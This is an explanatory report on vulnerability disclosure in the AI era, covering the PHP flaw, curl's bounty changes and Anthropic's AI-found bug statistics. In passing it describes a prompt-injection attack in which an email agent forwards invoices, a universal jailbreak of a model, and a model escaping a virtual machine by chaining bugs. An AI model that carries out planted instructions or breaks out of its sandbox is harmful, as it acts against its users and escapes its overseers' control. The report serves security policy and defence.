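# Vulnerability disclosure programmes and AI: which reports to accept, who checks them, and when to publish

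## How vulnerability disclosure works, and what AI has added to it

A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is an organisation's published channel and rules for receiving reports of security flaws from outsiders. Someone who finds a flaw can look up where to report it, which kinds of testing the organisation permits, and what to expect afterwards. VDPs are based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which people who know of a flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public, on an expected timetable.

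Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it gives attackers time to exploit it, but if it is never published, users can't protect themselves. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the handbook of a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this a "wicked problem" with no optimal formula. It reduces the work to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what to do about the flaw, and who else needs to know and when.

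Two international standards describe the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work between those steps, from checking a report to shipping the fix. CERT/CC adapts its list of phases from 30111. The most recent government guidance, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), cites 29147. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

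### One flaw, from report to patch

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released a fix for a flaw, CVE-2026-109618, after months that included nearly every step of the disclosure process and several ways it can go wrong. The bug is fairly ordinary. When a script exceeds its memory limit, PHP abandons the request and cleans up. If that happens while PHP is still preparing the request, the clean-up works on half-ready data and leaves memory in an inconsistent state, as the web host OVHcloud explains in *php2shell*. Combined with a related flaw, CVE-2026-109619, this could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password.

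The finder was Calif, a California security firm. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, had asked for an audit. Calif began work on 30 July using OpenAI's tools, and one of its researchers identified the exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Calif also reported the flaw, as finders often do.

Then the vendor acknowledges the report. CISA suggests doing so within two to three business days, and advises vendors to keep security reports out of the ordinary customer-support queue, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. Calif presumably got an acknowledgement easily, since the Foundation had invited the work. Someone the vendor doesn't know needs a published address, so CISA recommends that websites carry a small file called security.txt with the contact details and the policy.

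The next step is triage, which means checking whether the report is real, new and in scope, how severe the flaw is, and who must act on it. The PHP flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, but the Foundation had seen the same bug in a 2024 audit and had not treated it as an emergency. At that time nobody knew how to use the bug to run code on the server, but by August 2026 Calif had a way to do it. A severity rating depends on what the person doing the triage thinks an attacker can do, so it can go out of date.

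PHP's maintainers led the work on the fix, which took about two months because it needed major changes to the engine. At this stage, CISA advises the vendor to send the fix back to the finder for checking. When many parties must act together, a coordinator helps, typically a body such as CERT/CC or a national agency. In the PHP case, the AI company OpenAI took on much of that role. Its own account, *Patch the Planet*, describes a coalition led by OpenAI. The security firm Wiz, which had independently found both flaws, and the network company Cloudflare helped the coalition prepare protections before disclosure. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has since used the experience to draw up a five-stage response plan, in which maintainers decide who is told first.

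The flaw also needs a CVE identifier so that thousands of organisations know they are discussing the same bug. CVE Numbering Authorities issue these identifiers. CISA would like more vendors to become authorities because it considers a vendor best placed to describe flaws in its own product.

In the PHP case, secrecy began to fail at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when both CVE numbers started to spread on forums and social media, along with wrong claims about severity and timing. *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (Mynavi News, 2026) sets out the Foundation's timeline. PHP posted an advance notice at 19:30 and moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Around 20:00, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The video came down, but copies circulated. At 07:41 the next morning, Chainguard, a software supply-chain company that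 held the patch under embargo (an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date), published ready-built images containing the fix, more than six hours early. This let attackers study the fix before most users could install it.

CISA had warned in July that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. But telling fewer people can leave some distributors without updates ready when a vulnerability is published. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Linux distributions had the patches in advance and could prepare packages, while one volunteer-run repository had no updates that day and had to send its users elsewhere.

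The public advisory came out with the fix. A good advisory names the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, any known exploitation, the remedy and, with permission, the finder. National bodies then publicise it. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports same-day warnings from CISA and the EU's response team. The EU team noted that early exploits were already circulating.

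A fix protects no one until the downstream user, whom CERT/CC calls the "deployer", installs it. OVHcloud had 5,000 servers to patch and offered fifteen versions of PHP. Eight of those versions received no official fix, so its engineers adapted one themselves while customers had to wait. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Attackers take advantage of it, and in this case scanning began within hours. Even so, some three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* cited reports of millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. One consultant interviewed for the article cautioned that earlier break-ins may still surface.

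### Payment and deadlines

A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for valid reports. HackerOne, which sells both bounties and disclosure programmes, writes in *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* that a programme that does not pay per flaw can set a wide scope and accept reports on almost anything, while a bounty usually names specific targets, reward tiers and response times. Money attracts more skilled people and more attention. CISA treats payment as an optional addition to a disclosure programme. The law requires some organisations to run a basic disclosure programme.

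Vendors can pay for a report without requiring the researcher to keep it secret. CISA tells vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements, and Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix.

Disclosure deadlines exist because the vendor pays for the fix while its users bear the risk of waiting, and users cannot complain about a flaw they have never heard of. A finder who announces the publication date in advance gives the vendor a reason to put the fix ahead of new features. For a long time, the usual disclosure window (the time between the private report and publication) was 90 days. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Google's Project Zero is cutting its window in steps, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated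 vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 or 45 days depending on severity.

PHP's behaviour after 2024 is a decent argument for having some deadline. In a statement quoted in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the PHP Foundation admitted that work on a fix stalled and restarted over months. The security team worked by consensus and feared shipping the wrong fix. The Foundation itself called the delay "a structural failure", which Constantin (2026) uses as her title.

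It is less clear that a deadline would have produced a patch. The fixes under consideration risked breaking old code, opening new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions, and a deadline does not resolve that kind of engineering dispute. The details might have become public with no fix available. But keeping quiet was also risky because, as CISA points out, attackers may find the same flaw on their own.

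### Four kinds of report

AI has changed the volume and subject matter of vulnerability reports. Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents both to find bugs and to write reports. These figures come from one large company, but the trend is very likely similar elsewhere. Reports now fall into four kinds by subject, and it helps to consider each separately.

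The most familiar case is a software flaw found by a model, such as the PHP bug. It is in ordinary code, the maintainers can patch it, and the usual disclosure process works well enough for it. AI changes who can find such a flaw and how quickly.

AI products can also have conventional security flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point to CVE records for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries that developers use to build and run models. Another example would be a chatbot website that let one customer open another's conversations through a badly checked link, since that flaw would not involve the model.

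Prompt injection means planting text in material a model reads to make the model act against its user or operator. Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent that reads their email and can send replies. An attacker emails an employee an instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, and the agent does so. The attack works because the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction, even though every component may be working as programmed.

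A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give help that its safeguards, such as refusal training or an output filter, should have stopped. The person typing is usually the attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that drew out harmful answers to every malicious cyber request it tried, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. It took experts six hours to develop. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's weekly policy bulletin for security researchers, reports the finding but calls it "prompt-injection-class", which shows how easily even specialists confuse the two. The distinction matters for deciding who needs a warning, because a prompt injection typically harms the agent's user, while a jailbreak mostly endangers third parties whom the attacker targets with the model's help.

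Prompt injections and jailbreaks are "AI-enabled" in the sense that they would not exist without a model. The term also covers ordinary bugs that become dangerous in practice because a model can chain them into a serious attack. In one example from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, the security firm asked a cyber-focused OpenAI model to break out of a virtual machine, the sealed environment in which companies often run agents. The model got out three times, and the third time it found three previously unknown bugs and combined them into a working exploit.

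Wiz similarly claims that the PHP flaws had existed for decades and that proving them exploitable took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". The claim is probably partly right, but a human at Calif chose where the model should look, and we can't know whether a person would have managed it in 2026 without AI. Either way, a bug that a disclosure programme once filed as minor may later turn out to be serious.

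The four kinds differ in ways that determine how well the old routine fits each one. The table below shows tendencies, most of which have exceptions.

| Kind of report | Reproduces every time? | Complete fix? | Who can apply it? | Who else is exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw found by a model | Usually, on the same version and settings | Usually, a patch | The maintainer writes it; everyone running a copy installs it | Products that embed the software |
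| Conventional flaw in an AI product | Usually | Usually | The provider alone if it hosts the product; users too if it is a library | The product's other users, or everything built on the library |
| Prompt injection against an agent | Often not | Rarely; limits on what the agent can do reduce the harm | The agent's developer, with help from the model provider | Other agents that read similar material |
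| Jailbreak of a model | Often not | Rarely; the provider can block known versions or retrain | The provider, for a hosted model | Every product built on the model, and perhaps other models |

Cattell and colleagues explain the column on reproduction. One bad answer proves little, because a model is probabilistic and has no clear line between "exploited" and "not exploited". They compare it to a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly useless but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is worth having. Problems in hosted models are also harder to reproduce, because users cannot see which version they are using, and once the provider has changed something, nobody outside can reproduce the problem.

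The table's column on fixes is more contestable. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is more optimistic than the table about fixing universal jailbreaks (those that work across a wide range of prohibited requests). Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classes them as security vulnerabilities, a category it reserves for reproducible problems with a specific and feasible technical fix. Transluce concedes that a fix may not be possible for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep.

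### Scope, triage and timing

*Policy Pulse* recommended that programmes that take AI reports make three decisions before large numbers of reports arrived. Every disclosure programme has always had to make these decisions, which may be why it is easy to assume that the existing answers will do.

Scope is the choice of which reports to accept. CISA urges vendors to make it as broad as possible for security testing. But a company that has built a chatbot on someone else's model cannot fix a jailbreak of that model, so its rules have to state whether it wants such reports and where it will forward them. Triage is the choice of who checks a report and by what standard. An engineer who can confirm a memory bug in an afternoon may not know how many of fifty attempts must succeed for a jailbreak to count as real, or whether the answers it produced would help a criminal.

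Timing means deciding whom to tell and when. *Policy Pulse* says a universal jailbreak affects "an estimated hundreds of millions" of downstream API consumers, the organisations and developers whose products call a hosted model. The bulletin doesn't explain how it reached that figure, which looks more like a count of the people using those products. Even if the number is much smaller, warning everyone affected in confidence is difficult. PHP's maintainers could confidentially tell a few dozen distributors and hosts, and the information still leaked. A model provider with a flaw in every product built on its model has far more people to warn, and may have no finished patch to send them.

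## Intake rules for software flaws found with AI

PHP's maintainers had asked for the audit that found their flaw, so they never had to decide whether an AI-assisted report was worth opening. Most projects receive such reports without asking for them, often from strangers. They have to decide which ones an expert should check, and whether it should matter that a model found the flaw.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, thinks the use of AI to find a flaw mostly shouldn't affect whether a project accepts the report. Curl is a free data-transfer tool and library with perhaps thirty billion installations. His guide *Do excellent vulnerability reports* tells reporters that how they found a problem "rarely matters" to the people receiving the report, who want to know whether it is real and how bad it is. A flaw exposes users to the same harm whoever found it. If a project rejects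 a true report because a model wrote it, the flaw stays in the code, and attackers can run the same model to look for it.

A rule against reports made with AI is also hard to enforce. curl once made reporters declare on its submission form whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning users did little, because they could open a new account the next day. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 almost every report curl received had been made with AI to some degree. Banning AI use would now exclude nearly everyone, including good researchers.

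The argument for special rules is that AI has reduced the work of producing reports more than the work of checking them. Someone who spent a week finding a bug by hand had a reason to check it before writing it up, but an agent can produce both the finding and the write-up while its owner does something else. In *we built a hackbot* (2026), bounty hunters say that from Claude 4.6 onwards they could point an agent at a target, load their prepared instructions, and get real bugs back. But when a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model listed five "confirmed" flaws in curl, the security team still needed hours to determine that only one was a vulnerability.

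Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, gives a different reason for caring whether a flaw was found with AI. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he says he is tempted to assume that anyone else with a model can easily find whatever a model has found, which would make secrecy pointless. This matters more for deciding when to publish than for deciding which reports to accept, but it is a decent reason to ask reporters which tools they used.

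A programme can act on both arguments. It can judge each report by its evidence and still limit how many reports one sender submits.

### Bounties that stopped

curl had paid for reports through HackerOne since April 2019. Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026, and in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) he called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He knew AI could be useful. An interview excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* credits him with knowing of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The trouble was the incentive, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. A reporter who loses nothing by being wrong can send any number of guesses in the hope that one pays.

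The project moved its intake to GitHub at the same time, which Stenberg soon called a mistake. GitHub emailed reports in full, which risked leaking them, and the team could not publish the ones it rejected. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Its security.txt file now states that there is no bounty, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 13 March 2026 that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward.

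The reports then got better. By April 2026 they were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate and their quality was high, according to Stenberg's email of 11 April, though many described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Stenberg credits the tools rather than the end of the bounty. When someone asked him what curl had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The payments stopped, the reporting address moved twice and the models improved, all within a few months, so the effects can't be separated using curl's experience. Stenberg did see the flood dry up substantially in February, but he thought the move to GitHub might explain part of that.

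Ending the bounty didn't solve curl's workload problem. In July 2026, curl accepted no vulnerability reports by form or email, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called it the "summer of bliss" and conceded that attackers probably wouldn't pause for the month.

Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Over the past few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, hopes that outsiders will help to assess the reports and test the fixes before release. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. That may be reasonable for an exhausted volunteer team, but curl rates severity without knowing how each user runs the software, so a "medium"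 flaw could be serious in someone's product.

HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that paid for flaws in open-source projects, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. It had put 80% of its rewards towards findings and 20% towards fixes. In the pause notice, HackerOne cites AI-assisted research, which finds more flaws faster, and the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. This differs from curl's complaint in January, since true reports also add to the imbalance.

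The pause also cut off funding for the bug bounty of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. The project had taken part since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* makes clear that the project didn't choose to stop, so it would be wrong to list it among projects that ended their bounties because of bad AI reports.

Google's place on such lists is more doubtful. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) repeats InfoWorld's claim that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March. But Google later described agent-written reports as a large part of what it receives, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket ban, so the claim may refer to something narrower.

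### Rules about the report

The most common defence against invented flaws is to require a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw does what the reporter claims. Anthropic requires one in its bug bounty terms, dated May 2026. Reporters must validate every finding, and Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports "from automated scanners or written by AI" as "Not Applicable".

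That clause excludes less than it appears to. An AI-written report with a working proof passes, and a theoretical report by a human would fail the proof requirement anyway. The mention of AI mostly serves as a warning to people who paste in a model's output unread. Other terms in the same document probably do more to limit the number of reports. Anthropic wants one vulnerability per report unless the reporter has to chain several, pays once for several flaws with the same cause, and rewards only the first reproducible report when several describe the same flaw. Without such terms, an agent that found one faulty function could generate a separate claim for every place that uses it.

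Reporters can dispute a decision after a programme closes their report. When curl refused to issue a CVE, one reporter appealed to MITRE, which adjudicates such disputes. curl had to explain its reasoning three times between February and June 2026 before MITRE agreed with it. A programme that closes reports in bulk should therefore keep a short written reason for each.

Proof also doesn't filter out flaws that are real but don't matter. Stenberg complains of models that try strange sequences of curl's options until something unexpected happens. The resulting flaw may be reproducible but never occur in a real application. To deal with such flaws, a project has to say in advance what it promises to protect.

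Before the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, scanned its code with AI, its security team reviewed a threat model for each project. A threat model describes the attacks that the software is supposed to withstand. The foundation reports in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, and that it could drop findings that fell outside the model before maintainers saw them. A project that publishes its threat model lets outside reporters do the same filtering.

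A candidate patch helps with the fix, which is the next bottleneck. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic attaches a patch when it reports a flaw in other people's software, if it has the source code and its tools have produced one. It labels where the patch came from and offers to help make it fit for release. Stenberg also wants patches, and says that one that gets 80% of the way is still valuable. But maintainers have to review a patch as carefully as the report's claim, and another suggested patch would not have settled the PHP team's argument over which fix was safe.

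### Rules about the sender

Human review before a report is sent shifts the work of checking it back to the sender. Anthropic says a human security researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed the findings it reports, and it uses outside security firms for much of this work. OpenAI announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its rules for reporting flaws in other organisations' software also cover flaws found by automated analysis. Under its *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, when one of its security engineers finds a flaw, a second reviews the disclosure.

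A project can't verify that a stranger did the same. Stenberg instead asks for a first paragraph, written by a human, describing the problem and the harm it does in a few sentences. Someone who can't write it doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. A model could also write that paragraph, so the test works best when the team follows up with a question.

Anthropic labels its reports of flaws that were first found by AI, so the recipient knows that a well-written report may still be wrong and that someone else may soon find the same flaw. Anthropic loses little by labelling honestly, because its name is on the report anyway. Unknown reporters will leave the label off if they expect it to get their report rejected, as curl discovered, so labelling only works if the programme doesn't penalise it.

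Even careful senders can give a project more reports than it can handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Its policy is to try to agree a sustainable pace with a project before sending a large batch. This pacing doesn't apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which seems plainly right.

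This promise binds only one company. Twenty senders who each keep to a modest pace can still overwhelm a small team, so the project needs its own limit. One option is to accept reports only from people with a good record. Node.js has announced a minimum "Signal" for vulnerability reports, which is HackerOne's measure of how sound someone's past reports were.

But most of curl's reports come from people reporting to it for the first time, and CISA advises against making participation depend on limiting criteria, giving nationality and age as examples. Requiring a track record excludes careful newcomers as well as careless ones. Capping the number of unresolved reports a newcomer can have would be less restrictive, and would still stop an agent from sending fifty in an afternoon.

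Anthropic's OSS Scanner, by contrast, can send findings to maintainers without anyone at Anthropic reviewing them first. Maintainers of critical open-source projects can apply for the free service, which periodically scans their code with Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic does not apply its new disclosure deadlines to unreviewed findings. The arrangement is defensible because the maintainers have agreed to do the checking, but the same findings would be a nuisance to maintainers who had not asked for them.

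The scanner has helped to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that during an HTTP/2 upload, curl could keep using memory after releasing it. In rare conditions, a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on the user's machine. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. Stenberg praised the report and its ready-made test environment. The case is good evidence that the scanner can find serious bugs. It is weaker evidence for submitting raw scanner output, because a named person submitted this finding with an excellent reproduction.

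### An AI-assisted report under ordinary rules

A good report may need no AI rule. Hacktron AI, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to find flaws in OpenAI's systems and reported them through OpenAI's bug bounty, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. The researchers exploited a vulnerability in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, and obtained login tokens that could also open ChatGPT and GitHub. They used the tokens to reach an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository.

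They proved it by submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code) to the private repository. OpenAI could see the proof in its own system, so it did not have to rely on a description from a person or an AI. It carried out a security review and fixed the flaws. The people involved were experienced, one with more than a decade in security engineering, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner using Claude would send.

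The proof came close to the limit of what programmes usually allow. CISA suggests that programmes forbid changes to a system and limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm the flaw. A pull request changes nothing until someone accepts it, and the researchers reportedly left sensitive information alone. But an earlier copy of OpenAI's bounty rules limited researchers to their own accounts unless OpenAI authorised otherwise, so entering an employee's account would have needed permission. An agent that gathers proof unsupervised could easily go further, so whoever runs it has to set the limits beforehand.

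### What a proof requirement can miss

Strict proof rules will exclude some real findings. A programme that closed theoretical reports could have closed a report of the PHP flaw in 2024, before anyone had an exploit for it. Someone may also be able to spot a flaw in source code but not write an attack that uses it. On a live service, proving the flaw may mean opening a stranger's data.

Part of the answer is to ask for less than an exploit. Stenberg wants a reproducer, a script or small program that makes the flaw appear. Showing that a flaw leaves PHP's memory in a bad state is much easier than using it to take over a server. The project will need a reproducer anyway, because the developers turn it into a test for the fix, so a maintainer has to write one if the reporter doesn't. AI also weakens the objection somewhat, since a model that can find a bug can often draft the script that triggers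 it.

Some flaws cannot be demonstrated safely, and CISA's guidance allows for reports of them. It gives a summary of the vulnerability or a proof of concept as examples of minimum content, and lists a minimised proof of concept, a write-up and an assessment of impact as parts of an ideal report. Requiring a reproducer seems reasonable for code that anyone can download and run. For a hosted service, a precise explanation should be enough when a demonstration would harm someone. It is hard to know how many true reports a stricter rule rejects, because few people revisit a report after closing it.

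### A sample scope clause

A small software project could adapt the following text. It covers flaws in code and leaves jailbreaks and other model behaviour to a separate clause.

> We accept reports of security flaws in our current release, whether a person or an AI tool found them. Begin with a few sentences of your own that explain the flaw and who it could harm. Include a script or steps that trigger the flaw, and name the version you tested. We do not need a full exploit. If a demonstration would be unsafe, tell us why and show us the cause. Behaviour that our documentation describes or warns about is out of scope, unless you can show realistic harm to users. Tell us if you used AI to find the flaw or write the report. We will not reject a report for this, but do not send unreviewed tool output unless we have agreed to receive it. If you have more than three findings, send the most serious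 and ask us how quickly to send the rest. Report any flaw under active attack immediately. We welcome suggested patches, but please tell us whether you have tested them.

Part 1 settles the question of origin, which avoids arguments about how much AI use is too much. It specifies the current release because it's easy to find flaws in old versions that the project has already fixed. Part 2 gives the team a paragraph they can read in a minute. A reporter who can't answer a question about it probably hasn't understood the finding.

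The exception in part 3 allows reports about flaws like PHP's in 2024 and about live systems, and the requirement to "show us the cause" prevents reporters from using it to submit guesses. Part 4 works only if the documentation is good, so a project with thin documentation should expect to argue about it. The rules include "realistic harm" because a documented behaviour can still be dangerous, and a maintainer who wrote the warning may be slow to see that.

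Under part 5, the team asks reporters for a label and removes their reason to lie about it. The label can also help the team judge how soon someone else may find the flaw. The number in part 6 is arbitrary; a company with a full-time security team could set it far higher. The exception for active attacks matters more than the number, because users stay exposed while a reporter waits their turn to report such a flaw.

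Part 7 makes patches optional because a reporter who understands a flaw may not know the code well enough to fix it. Part 8 lets the project sign up for a service like OSS Scanner later without inviting everyone else to send similar material. A programme that pays reporters should add that it pays once per underlying cause. Otherwise, reporters will lose money by following part 6 and will ignore it.

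## Triage of AI-found reports: who checks them and what the numbers show

Once a report meets the intake rules, someone has to check whether it is correct. The usual first step is to reproduce the flaw by running the reporter's script against the version named in the report. Anyone with the code can do this, including the finder, a hired security firm, the staff of a bounty platform, the maintainer or a second AI model.

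The triager also has to check for duplicates. Maintainers are best placed to do this because they can see every open report. A bounty platform has only the reports submitted through it, and a finder can see only their own and the public ones. Checking for duplicates is now more work because the same flaw can be reported several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

The next check is reachability, meaning whether an attacker can get to the faulty code from outside. For example, a function may crash when it receives a negative length, but an attacker can't use the bug if every part of the program that calls the function rejects negative lengths first. A model or a hired firm can trace those calls, but it is harder for them to determine what the project promises to protect or which odd configurations people run, so the maintainer usually has to decide whether the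 code is reachable. Rating severity takes the same knowledge. Finally, the maintainers assign someone to fix the bug, or pass it on if it is in a library they bundle.

After confirming a report, a project still has more work to do. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg says his days involve writing patches, working out when bugs entered the code, drafting advisories and keeping reporters and the curl team informed, as well as verifying claims. An outside firm can take over the early checks, but the project still has to do most of the rest.

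### What Anthropic's 94.2% covers

The best public figures on this work come from Anthropic. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is one of Anthropic's more persistent critics, but his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) credits Anthropic with being the first to do this work publicly enough for outsiders to examine.

Claude models search open-source code for candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage. Six outside security firms reproduce some of the candidates, decide whether each is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report. Anthropic sends others to maintainers without that check, for example when a project has asked for unreviewed findings. The table gives Anthropic's totals up to 2 November 2026 and percentages calculated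 from them.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Reported without a firm's check | 3,225 | 63.4% of reports |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

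The 94.2% means the firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they looked at. A finding counts as a true positive if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. So the figure measures how often Claude was right about the code, and is a much weaker guide to how many new vulnerabilities the maintainers learned of. Anthropic calls it only a proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches are slow to arrive.

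The figure also excludes most of the candidates, because the firms have not reviewed 31,590 of them, including the 3,225 that Anthropic sent out directly. The reviewed findings don't look like a random sample either, since Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws. Of the 1,868 reviewed findings for which it publishes both Claude's severity rating and the firm's, Claude had rated 77% critical or high and only 34 findings low. A maintainer who receives a batch of low-severity findings therefore can't assume that 94% will hold up.

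The 12.4% patch rate is low partly because many of the reports are recent. In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,298 findings that maintainers had received, including those already fixed. That suggests more than half of the 5,087 counted in November were at most eight weeks old. The 629 patches would be about 27% of September's total, which is still low for flaws that Anthropic had picked out as serious.

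### Why one count has 217 fixes and the other 629

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker picture of Project Glasswing, the Anthropic initiative behind these reports. Garrity, who wrote it, works from Anthropic's disclosure ledger. Each entry there begins as a coded fingerprint, which lets outsiders confirm later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. Of 7,349 entries, he counts 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 fixes. (His table has 1,670 duplicates, but 1,654 is the number that makes the categories add up.)

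The ledger and the dashboard show nearly the same number of findings received by maintainers, but they differ on how many of those now have a patch. The ledger has 217 fixed entries and 4,866 that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, for a total of 5,083. The dashboard's total is 5,087.

The most likely reason is the delay before publication. Anthropic reveals the project and type of bug only when a finding's disclosure window closes. If it also waits until then to mark the entry as fixed, hundreds of patched flaws will still be listed as "disclosed".

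That probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Garrity found the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger had 202 fixed entries. Anthropic's policy, as Garrity quoted it in June, was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. By 2 November, at least 55 days had passed since each of the 421 patches, yet the ledger had gained only 15 fixed entries. Anthropic may be waiting longer for many flaws, or it may be slow to update the ledger, which it does in occasional batches. VulnCheck also suspects that a bug inflates the number of entries marked as disclosed.

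The ledger's count of 217 fixes is the safer figure for readers who want one they can check, but 629 is probably closer to the number maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's count. VulnCheck's claim that there were only 15 more fixes in two months is very likely wrong, because the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over the same period.

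In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. So VulnCheck also seems wrong to treat the jump in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. The 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of outside discovery.

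The duplicates are still embarrassing for Anthropic, which admits that it had already reported many of them. They make up 22.5% of the ledger. After Anthropic stopped counting them, the total number of reports it had sent directly to maintainers fell. It doesn't say that the total for firm-reviewed reports fell, so most of the repeats were probably in the unreviewed batches. Some maintainers presumably had to work out for themselves that two reports described the same bug.

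Press coverage has added some arithmetic errors. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that "almost 13%" of 5,276 validated, unique vulnerabilities had reached maintainers. The number that reached them is 4,866, which is 12.8% of all the candidates but 92% of 5,276. The 5,276 are the entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, and not all of them have been validated. The magazine also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of all findings, but the correct figure is 0.57%. Either way, the percentage isn't very informative, because the total includes nearly 33,000 findings that nobody has sent to maintainers to fix.

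### Forty-five reports to curl

The curl project offers a check on what happens when a maintainer judges unreviewed findings. Its team had enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and on 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Claude's analysis rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdict on all of them:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
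- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 was completely wrong, and the suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about

So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem in the code, which is close to the outside firms' 94.2%. Only 11% identified a vulnerability. A programme that quotes an accuracy rate for its AI reports should say whether it counts all real problems or only vulnerabilities.

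Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% of the reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference is because curl has been raising its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The project has also had years of scans and audits, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find than most software. The press figures that circulated in November, with 19 of 34 reports rejected and six confirmed, were an interim count.

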